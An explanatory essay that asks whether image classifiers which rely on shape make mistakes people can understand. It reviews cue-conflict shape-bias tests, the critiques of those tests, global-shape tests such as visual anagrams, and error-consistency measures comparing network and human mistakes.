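# Do image classifiers that rely on shape make mistakes people can understand?

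## What it means for a classifier's mistake to be understandable

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers (a common size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers), passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces a probability for each name on the list. Its answer is the name with the highest probability. The network learns how to do this from examples rather than from rules written by people. During training, an optimisation procedure goes through many labelled pictures and gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the correct label gets a higher probability.

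The best image classifiers match or beat people on ordinary photographs, but they can fail on pictures that people find easy, for reasons people cannot see. One proposed remedy is to make classifiers rely on an object's shape, as people do, in the hope that their remaining mistakes will make sense to us. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what "make sense" means and what counts as a mistake.

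### ImageNet and the sixteen categories

Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its builders organised it using WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns into a hierarchy of kinds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection held 14,197,122 images in August 2014. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the smaller set from the yearly competition described in that paper, in which each picture has exactly one label. In 2012 this set had 1,000 classes and 1,431,167 images.

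ImageNet gives each image one label, which is often too few and sometimes wrong. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate that 15 to 21% of the images in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, show objects from more than one class. Some classes also overlap by definition. "Tabby cat" and "tiger cat" are separate classes, although most dictionaries treat every tiger cat as a tabby. And a good share of the pictures labeled "tiger cat" actually show tigers. A mistake on ImageNet is therefore, strictly, a disagreement with a label. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models and found that nearly half were not mistakes. Another 40% were obviously wrong to the reviewers, and those are the mistakes that need explaining.

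To compare a network with people, researchers need a shorter list of categories, because few people can name a hundred breeds of dog. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). People click on one of the 16 after a brief look at a picture. The network still produces its 1,000 probabilities, which the researchers assign to the 16 categories using WordNet's "kind of" relation. For example, a German shepherd is a kind of dog, so its probability goes to "dog". They discard classes that belong to none of the 16, add up the probabilities within each category, and take the category with the largest sum as the network's answer.

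*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) uses a later version of the procedure, which covers 227 of the 1,000 classes and averages the probabilities within a category instead of adding them. This matters because ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds. If a network gave every class the same probability, adding would make its answer "dog", while averaging would produce a sixteen-way tie. Under either rule, confusing a tabby with a tiger cat doesn't count as a mistake, since both are "cat".

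### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known picture in this literature shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made it for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The top three answers from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%). The network gave the same three labels in the same order for a patch of elephant skin with no animal outline. It had recognised the cat in the original photograph, where its top answer was tabby cat (71.1%). When the answers are grouped into 16 categories, the result for the altered picture is plainly "elephant", because the indri drops out, as no category includes lemurs, and the black swan's share goes to "bird". People who look at pictures of this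 type nearly always go by the shape.

A cue is a property of the image that can indicate the class. The picture has at least two cues, since the outline indicates a cat and the skin indicates an elephant. A feature is a pattern that the trained network detects and uses in its decision. Geirhos and colleagues keep the two words apart, which is useful because a network can give hardly any weight to a cue that is in plain view. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, restates Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition of a feature as a function that turns an image into a single number, with mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is useful if that number correlates strongly with the label. This definition doesn't require that a person be able to see the pattern.

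Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics are the same across a region. Any two patches of the elephant skin, for example, have about the same mix of wrinkles. Shape consists of contours, including those inside the silhouette, such as the lines of the cat's face. Local shape means the contours and parts that fit within a small patch of the image, like a pointed ear or a paw. Global shape is the arrangement of those parts across the whole object, with the ears above the face and the back running down to the tail. A network can use one kind of shape without the other. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested a network on silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines, and their results suggested that it used some local shape but no global shape. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*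 describes how experimenters separated the two by scrambling the parts of a silhouette, which destroys the global shape but leaves many of the local edges intact.

There is no sharp line between texture and local shape. Even a wrinkle has a contour, and bottles that each have a shape form a texture when they fill a wall. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Studies that define the two differently can reach different conclusions about the same network.

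The remaining term, spatial frequency, describes how finely brightness varies across an image. In the elephant cat, the low frequencies form a grey blob with roughly the proportions of a cat, and the high frequencies add the wrinkles, whiskers and sharp edges. Blurring is a low-pass filter, which means it removes the high frequencies and keeps the low ones. Subtracting the blurred picture from the original leaves the high frequencies.

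### What "large" can mean

Advocates of the remedy often want networks to rely on "larger" features. The word can mean coarse (low in spatial frequency), spatially extended, or shape-based, and people switch between these meanings because the three properties tend to occur together in everyday scenes. The elephant cat shows how they can occur separately. A small square cut from the flank of a blurred copy is coarse, but it covers only a fraction of the animal and contains no shape. A thin pencil outline of the cat spans the whole animal and shows only its shape, yet it consists largely of high frequencies, and a strong enough blur erases it. The wrinkled skin is extended in the sense that it covers the entire body, but it is still texture. Shape features can also be tiny, like the tip of an ear.

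A method that favours one kind of large-scale structure may do nothing for the others. An experiment by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, gives an idea of how much these kinds can differ. The researchers cut photographs into a grid, shuffled the pieces, and measured how much of its original accuracy a classifier kept. With a 3-by-3 grid, whose pieces are about 75 pixels wide, a ResNet-50 kept 83%. With a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are half that width, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. When the researchers left the layout alone and smoothed away the texture, the network kept 80%. The network could therefore do without much of either the overall arrangement or the fine surface detail. It seems to have needed structure of an intermediate size, the parts of objects that stay intact in the first shuffle but are broken up in the second.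 "Texture" is not a good name for this structure, and neither is "shape" unless one specifies which kind of shape.

### Four senses of "understandable"

In the weakest sense, a classifier's mistake is understandable if people also get the image wrong. Error consistency, the usual statistic for comparing errors, measures only whether a network and a person are right and wrong on the same images more often than expected by chance. If the picture shows a cat, the person answers "dog" and the network answers "oven", this counts as agreement because both are wrong.

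A stricter standard requires the network to give the same wrong answer a person would. People tend to confuse related things. In the eye-tracking study *Comparing object recognition in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2021), participants had trouble with pairs such as dog and cat, or fish and snake. A network that mistook a cat for a dog would be making an error people also make, unlike one that answered "oven".

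A mistake is explicable if a person who is told the network's answer can see what caused it. It is predictable if a person can foresee it before being told. Both definitions concern what a person can work out about the mistake, so a mistake can meet either one even if people would not make it themselves.

The elephant cat shows that a mistake can be understandable in one sense but not in another. People answer "cat", so they don't share the network's mistake, but once they are told that it answered "elephant", the skin makes the cause obvious. If the network had given its runner-up answer, indri, most people wouldn't understand why, even though the same skin was probably responsible. Someone who knows that this network relies on texture would predict the mistake, but someone who assumes that it works like human vision would expect "cat".

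A mistake can be shared and predictable but still inexplicable. In their 2018 study of distorted images, Geirhos and colleagues added strong random noise to photographs, and ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, answered "bottle" to almost all of them, whatever they showed. After a dozen such pictures anybody could predict the next answer, but nobody could explain it by looking, because there is no bottle in the noise. Many of these errors were probably shared, in the sense that people would also get the picture wrong, since people in the 2021 tests got fewer than one in five of the noisiest pictures right. But people seldom gave the network's wrong answer, because their wrong guesses in the 2018 study were spread more or less evenly over the 16 categories.

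The bottle case also shows that people can predict an error either by looking at the picture or by knowing which errors the network tends to make. Advocates of shape have the first way in mind. If they think it is the only useful one, I suspect they are wrong, because people can easily plan around a tendency that everyone knows about.

### The claim as a chain

The case for shape depends on three claims: training changes the features a network uses, the new features change its errors, and the changed errors make sense to people. Each of the first two claims can be true even if the next one is false.

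Good evidence supports the link from training to features. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers on conflicting pictures like the elephant cat rose from 22% to 81%. The test measures answers, though, and the features are inferred from them. The evidence for the link from features to errors is weaker, because a network can go by shape when shape and texture conflict and still fail elsewhere in ways that people do not. For example, Geirhos and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses images altered to raise the network's error, increased the share of shape answers, but that turning a picture by 90 degrees then led to a 50% drop in accuracy. No statistic computed from a network's answers can establish the last link, from errors to people's understanding of them, so testing it requires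 showing people the errors and asking them.

The chain is appealing for a practical reason, which is that nobody can test a classifier on every image it will be given. The 2018 study of distortions gives the example of a self-driving car in a shower of confetti, which a human driver would handle immediately, even the first time. If a system failed only where a person would expect trouble, its builders could foresee the failures and its users would know when to trust an answer and when to check it. Both benefits require mistakes to be predictable. If a mistake can be explained, that helps people work out afterwards what went wrong.

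Both the hope and the doubts about it appear in the comments on Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), a LessWrong forum post about adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that people barely notice but that alter a network's answer. Davis worried that a network which seems to recognise birds may have learned some strange set of images that leaves out many obvious birds. One commenter complained that networks put too much weight on high-frequency detail and answer confidently even when the detail and the overall shape disagree, as ResNet-50 did with the elephant cat. (The commenter equated overall shape with low frequencies, but the pencil outline shows that this is only half right.) Someone pointed out in reply that the complaint no longer held for very large networks. The evidence under discussion was ViT-22B, a very large network that gave 87%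 shape answers on the conflict test, compared with 96% for people.

The reply's defender conceded that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" but said they would "look less weird to you because of the shape bias". This means that the mistakes would be easier to understand, but not necessarily fewer, and no one in the thread offered a test of the claim with human subjects. The sceptic granted that larger networks make fewer mistakes on familiar kinds of image, but asked whether they also behave more like people on unfamiliar ones, and if so, why. The answer was that neither human vision nor a network generalises very well to the truly unfamiliar, and that people manage through language, reflection and deliberate experiment. If that is right, a network could learn fully human visual features and still lack much of what keeps people from making its mistakes.

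## Measuring whether a classifier uses shape or texture

The figures of 87% shape answers for ViT-22B and 96% for people come from a test that Geirhos and colleagues built around pictures like the elephant cat. The test has become the standard way to measure whether a network relies on shape. It produces a single number, and critics have disputed almost every step that leads to it.

### The cue-conflict experiment

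Geirhos and colleagues first collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 categories, and made greyscale, silhouette and line-drawing versions of them. People and networks did about equally well on the colour and greyscale photographs. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was larger still on line drawings. These results could mean that networks need texture, but the researchers recognised that a network trained only on photographs might also fail on line drawings because they are unfamiliar. They therefore needed pictures that kept some of the look of a photograph but in which shape and texture indicated different categories.

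Style transfer can produce such pictures. It runs an object photograph and a texture image through a trained network. It records the network's responses at each location in the photograph, which preserves the layout. For the texture image, it records only which responses tend to occur together across the whole picture, so the layout is lost. An optimisation then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches both sets of records.

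The textures came from 48 images, three per category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Manufactured objects seldom have a texture of their own, so the researchers used images of many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. They replaced any source image that any of their four networks misclassified, because a network can't classify a picture by a texture it doesn't recognise. They made five pictures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, which left 1,200 cue-conflict images.

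Ten people each saw the full set in a 47-minute session, sitting in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the picture for 200, then a patch of random noise for another 200. The noise was meant to cut short feedback from later to earlier stages of human vision, because the networks in the test pass information in only one direction. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions were to "click on the object category that you see", with no mention of shape or texture.

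When people named either the shape category or the texture category, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

A separate group of ten people saw the same pictures and were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture. They still showed a substantial preference for shape, which Geirhos and colleagues took as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore. But some of the human preference for shape probably arises because people can't tell what the texture is. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these pictures. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. People had recognised nearly all of the texture images before style transfer, so style transfer itself seems to make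 the textures hard to recognise.

### What the formula leaves out

The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of pictures for which the answer was the shape category, and N_texture is the number for which it was the texture category. Other answers are not counted. Suppose a network gives the shape category for 60 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture category for 2, and something else for the remaining 1,138. Its shape bias is 60/62, or 0.97, which is higher than the human score even though the network did not give the shape category for 95% of the pictures.

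A classifier that guesses at random names the shape and the texture equally often, so its shape bias is about 0.5. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, tested an untrained AlexNet, with random weights. It named the right shape for 5.75% of the pictures, slightly less than the 6.25% (one in sixteen) expected from guessing. Its shape bias was still 0.466, higher than that of any of the four trained networks in the original experiment.

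They propose multiplying the shape bias by the share of all pictures for which the network named the shape, then taking the square root. This lowers the untrained AlexNet's score to 0.164 and that of the imaginary network above from 0.97 to 0.22. Geirhos and colleagues did plot how often each network named either cue, and they noted that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. But other researchers usually quote the shape bias.

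The ratio also hides how good a network is at using both cues. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. They add a complaint about the list of allowed answers. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without a rabbit category records "cat", much as the indri dropped out of the results for the elephant cat. On average, the convolutional networks they tested got 20% of shapes and 30% of textures right with the short list. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. (A convolutional network, or CNN, applies the same small filters at every position in the image. All the networks so far except ViT-22B are of this kind.)

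### Objections to the pictures and the icons

One of Burgert and colleagues' three objections to the experiment is that the texture images also contain shape. For example, a picture of many chairs contains chair legs and backs, and style transfer copies parts of their outlines onto the picture of a boat. A network that classifies the result as a chair may therefore be responding to local shape.

Another complaint is that style transfer applies texture to the whole image. In a picture of an airplane made from clocks, the clocks also fill the sky, so there is evidence for "clock" everywhere, but only the airplane's outline is evidence for "airplane". A network that adds up local evidence will tend to classify the image as "clock" even if it has no particular bias toward texture.

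Two other experiments support this complaint. In a control, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, which weakened the networks' preference for texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues blanked out the background of the cue-conflict images and retested 86 networks. The networks' shape scores (on the corrected version of the score) rose substantially, although the networks were unchanged. The gain was about as large as the gain from retraining networks on repainted photographs. A good part of the reported texture bias therefore comes from how much of the frame the texture fills.

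The remaining objection is that the answer format may have biased people toward shape. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, so someone unsure of what they had seen might look for the icon with a matching outline. This is plausible, but we can't tell from these experiments how much it matters. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but their study didn't include any cue-conflict images.

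### Taking one cue away

A more basic complaint is that cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, whereas in ordinary photographs the two agree. For those photographs, it is more useful to ask how much worse the network would do without one of the cues. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, call the first property cue preference and the second feature reliance. A network could rely on shape for most photographs and still follow texture whenever the two conflict.

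The grid-shuffling results in the previous section come from an experiment on reliance by Burgert and colleagues. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid was meant to remove global shape, and shuffling a 6-by-6 grid to remove local shape as well. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but mostly spares strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled picture from having seen the original.

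The percentages below are shares of the original accuracy. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between every pair of patches. CLIP is a system trained to match images with their captions.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle (global shape) | 6-by-6 shuffle (local shape) | Smoothing (texture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
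| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP's ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Because the basic ResNet-50 loses far more to the fine shuffle than to the smoothing, Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like this one depend mainly on local shape and are not biased towards texture. They also find that the dependence is not fixed by the design of the network, since a modern training recipe more than doubles what the same ResNet-50 keeps after the fine shuffle. CLIP's network comes very close to the human figures. (The pattern is particular to everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical or satellite images lean on other cues.)

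One weakness is that the photographs were mostly those a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, which might make that network look better than it is or favor pictures with several cues it can use. A more serious weakness is that the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Accuracy may therefore fall further after the shuffle even for a network that uses shape and texture equally.

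Jiang and colleagues tried to put the two alterations on a common scale. They described each picture by a long list of simple measurements, made without any trained network, of how strongly patterns of different widths and orientations appear in each part of it. From the unaltered photographs they worked out which combinations of these measurements best separate the 16 categories. They then computed

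J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

for the unaltered and the altered pictures. The damage done by an alteration is 1 − J_altered / J_unaltered. If blurring halves the ratio, the damage is 0.5, and the fair comparison is with a change to shape that also scores 0.5.

Comparing alterations with equal damage scores reversed the result. All five CNNs tested lost more accuracy when blurring removed texture than when warping distorted shape, so texture now appeared to matter more.

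This doesn't settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the scale. They replaced the shuffle with a smooth warp, which bends parts of objects without cutting them up, and used ordinary blur to remove texture. But blur also weakens contours, and in their own check it reduced one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value, so some of what they count as loss of texture is loss of fine shape. The scale is also somewhat unreliable, because they fitted it to the same 800 pictures on which they then used it, with up to 512 numbers per picture. Fitting so many numbers to so few pictures can make the unaltered categories look better separated than they are. In both studies, older CNNs did worse when an alteration disturbed small-scale structure, whether one calls that structure shape or texture.

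### Showing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues built a test, REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. They chose ten ImageNet categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each category. For the shape pictures, they cut the object out of its background, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, they cropped patches of several sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, a much smaller gap than with the cue-conflict images.

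Each picture's score depends on where the network ranks the correct label among all its possible answers. The score is 1 if the correct label is first, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/100 if it is hundredth. A network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures. Unlike the two parts of the shape-bias ratio, these can both be high.

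The new scores rank networks very differently. The table gives a few of the results, including those for BagNet-33, a CNN restricted to patches 33 pixels wide, so it cannot use the overall shape of large objects.

| Network | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, trained on mixed and masked photographs | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
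| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| AlexNet | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias, but its shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity are both lower than the standard ResNet-50's. It seems to have reached its high ratio by becoming worse at texture, without becoming better at shape. The network trained on mixed and masked photographs (with pieces of one picture pasted into another and some areas blanked out) has a slightly lower shape bias than the standard ResNet-50 but the highest shape sensitivity of the five networks. AlexNet, which had the highest shape bias in the original experiment, has much lower shape sensitivity than ResNet-50.

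REFINED-BIAS has limitations too. Its pictures don't put shape and texture in conflict, so the test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which one it would follow. The shapes and textures also come from different categories, so comparing a network's sensitivity to each partly means comparing categories, such as hourglasses and strawberries. The results depend heavily on which categories are chosen. When Kim and colleagues tried categories without a distinctive shape or surface, training methods designed to promote the use of shape no longer produced a significant shift towards it.

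They judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected, one of which was that adversarial training should favour neither shape nor texture. Their finding about adversarial training would be weaker evidence if it depended on that expectation. But the raw drop in shape sensitivity doesn't depend on it, and a quite different kind of test supports the same conclusion.

### Testing global shape

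The contours in REFINED-BIAS include both the outline of the whole object and small, distinctive details, so a network can do well on them with local shape alone. Baker and colleagues found early evidence that networks rely on local shape alone when they tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer network.

In their tests, VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five answers for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, which is impossible without some use of contours. It did so for only 2 of 40 line drawings of objects and 2 of 20 photographs of glass figurines. The difference was puzzling at first, but the network's mistakes suggested that it used local features of the contour, such as straight edges, rather than the overall shape. For a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight segments, its answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which all have straight edges.

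The researchers tested this idea by altering six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, each in two ways. In one version, they scrambled the parts to destroy the overall shape. The correct label stayed in the network's top five guesses for five of the six, while people who saw these pictures for one second named 23% of them. In the other version, the researchers kept the overall shape but cut small, saw-like teeth into the outline. People named 92% of these, and the network got none right.

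The contrast is striking, but it rests on six silhouettes, chosen because the network had already succeeded on them. Counting an answer as correct when the right label is among the network's top five is also a generous standard. The network often labeled the saw-toothed pictures as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, an understandable mistake because a jagged edge looks a bit like curly fur.

The visual-anagram test of Doshi and colleagues shows that some networks trained to recognise objects do represent global shape. In 2018, Baker and colleagues had concluded that such networks don't represent it at all, which was a reasonable reading of the two networks they studied.

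A visual anagram is a picture made of 16 square pieces that shows one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. The researchers made them with a diffusion model, a program that generates a picture to match a text description by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the model computed one correction that would make the picture look more like a wolf and another that would make a rearranged copy look more like an elephant. The researchers put the pieces of the second correction back in their original order, added the two corrections together, and continued to the next step.

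The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine animals. A pair counts as correct only if the network identifies both animals correctly. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right. A network that used only the contents of the pieces, not their positions, would give the same answer both times, so it would never get a pair right. A network might also use the small patterns that form where two pieces meet, but BagNets, which can use information from across these seams and little further, got between 1% and 6% of the pairs right.

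The standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, or 12 of the 72 pairs. An ordinary ViT scored 23.6%. A ViT of the same size from SigLIP, a system trained like CLIP on images and text, scored 77.8%, although the two ViTs score within two percentage points of each other on ImageNet. The highest scores approached those of people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second and chose from nine icons.

Further experiments indicate how the better networks achieve their scores. In one, the researchers blocked the exchange of information between chosen image patches in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, which had scored 61%. The score collapsed when each patch in the middle layers could exchange information only with its close neighbours, but barely changed when it could do so only with patches further away. The researchers also compared networks' internal responses to different pictures.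 In ResNet-50, the responses to a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces remained more alike than the responses to two wolves made from different pieces, right up to the last layer. In one of the high-scoring networks, the two wolves became the more similar pair in the later layers.

That comparison matters because the anagrams look like paintings, which may be part of the reason a network trained on ImageNet photographs does badly on them. SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from much larger and more varied collections. Given the internal responses, unfamiliar style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain some of it.

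Anagram scores and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64 across the 86 networks. But Doshi and colleagues found that three methods that raised shape bias substantially had little or no effect on the anagram score: training on repainted photographs, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer. The anagram score also predicted other behaviour better than shape bias did. Its correlation with resistance to image noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with the tendency to rely on the object rather than the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

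### What a high shape-bias score establishes

A network with a high shape score, like ViT-22B, nearly always picks the shape when it recognises one of the two cues in a blended picture. This shows that it is not simply adding up whatever surface fills most of the frame, which ResNet-50 often seems to do.

A rise in the score is much harder to interpret. In a 2024 study of more than 100 trained networks, Doshi and colleagues found that higher shape bias came from recognizing shapes better and, to an equal or greater degree, recognizing textures worse. No network, even among those with a shape bias close to that of people, named the correct shape for more than 52.5% of the cue-conflict images. Reports of shape bias should therefore include how many shapes and how many textures the network got right. Even then, the network could be recognizing only local shapes, so showing that it uses the arrangement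 of a whole object requires a test like the anagrams.

The formula also leaves out most of the mistakes that need explaining, which is a bigger problem for judging whether people can understand a network's mistakes. Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19 the outline of an airplane filled with otter fur. Its top answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", which match neither the shape nor the fur. Such answers don't affect shape bias, however often they occur. Only answers that match the texture lower the score, such as "elephant" for the cat with elephant skin, and people can usually see why a network gives those. A network whose shape bias rises from 22% to 81% may therefore have stopped making a kind of mistake that was already easy to explain, and the score doesn't measure how often it still gives answers that match neither shape nor texture.

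## Measuring whether people and classifiers make the same mistakes

Researchers can also compare a network's mistakes with people's directly, without working out which cue caused them. They show both the same pictures, mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether both get the same pictures wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a person and a network that each miss 10 pictures out of 100 may miss the same 10 or have no misses in common.

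### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two observers agree is misleading, because observers who are usually right will agree most of the time. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of two observers with 95% accuracy, who must agree on at least 90% of the pictures even if they never miss the same one. The paper therefore proposes error consistency (κ), a score that discounts chance agreement. Its formula is the same as Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check how far two raters agree, but its application to records of right and wrong answers is new.

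Let p1 and p2 be the two observers' accuracies. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both are right on a share p1·p2 of the pictures and both are wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The agreement to expect by chance is the sum:

expected = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

The observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both were in fact right or both wrong. Then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

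The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is what that would be if the two observers agreed on every picture. A κ of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the observers tend to fail on different pictures.

Suppose a person and a model classify 100 pictures. The person misses 20, the model misses 10, and 6 of the misses coincide.

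| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 14 | 6 |

They agree on 76 + 6 = 82 pictures, so the observed agreement is 0.82. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. That makes κ = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. By chance they would have shared two errors instead of six.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ by assuming that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and makes independent errors on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. Otherwise, κ is that share multiplied by a correction, which for right-or-wrong records is 2·p1(1 − p1) / (1 − expected), where p1 is the person's accuracy. In the example the correction is 0.32 / 0.26, or 1.23, so a κ of 0.31 corresponds to copying on 25 pictures. Copying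 would account for five of the shared errors and chance for the sixth. This is only a way of reading the score, since the share depends on who copies from whom. It would be 44% if the person copied from the model.

A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way, as the inventors of the measure acknowledge. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* that whether an observer gets a picture right can depend heavily on how uncertain the picture is. Two quite different systems may fail on the same photograph simply because it is murky.

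### Unequal accuracy caps the score

If all 10 of the model's misses fall on pictures that the person also missed, agreement is as high as it can be, yet κ is only 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62, because the person also missed 10 pictures that the model got right. In general, the observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|, so κ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. A perfect model gets a κ of exactly 0 with any person who makes a mistake, which is odd for a measure of similarity. Once networks become more accurate than people, there is therefore a trade-off between accuracy and consistency.

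The cap also affects how to read the first results. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues computed κ for the cue-conflict images, counting an answer as correct if it named the shape. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. But κ between a person and ResNet-50 couldn't exceed about 0.12, because the ten participants named the shape 77.5% of the time on average and ResNet-50 only 18%. For line drawings, which people got right 87% of the time and ResNet-50 14%, the cap was about 0.05. The near-zero scores on these two sets therefore mostly reflect the network's low accuracy. On silhouettes, the accuracies were closer and the cap was about 0.55. Silhouettes were also the only one of these three sets on which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had a higher κ with people.

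Ordinary photographs provide better evidence of a real difference. People and networks were both right about 96% of the time on them, yet the researchers still found a large gap. But only two people took that test, and at 96% accuracy there are few errors to compare.

The networks agreed closely with one another. CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, which its builders called the best current model of the primate visual system. On the cue-conflict images, its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. The comparison between the two networks is much more reliable than the ones with people, because both networks named the shape 18% of the time and so the cap on κ didn't affect the result.

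### The model-vs-human benchmark

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues built a public benchmark around the measure, model-vs-human, which has supplied most of the later evidence. It contains 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 trials from 90 observers. Five sets each contain one kind of altered image: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The other twelve use alterations such as blur, noise, low contrast, false colours and rotation, most at several strengths. The researchers could not reuse the human answers from their 2018 study of distortions because each participant had seen different images, and κ requires several observers to judge the same ones.

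They chose to test a few people thoroughly in a laboratory instead of many people online, and most of the sets had only four participants. As in the cue-conflict experiment, each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise.

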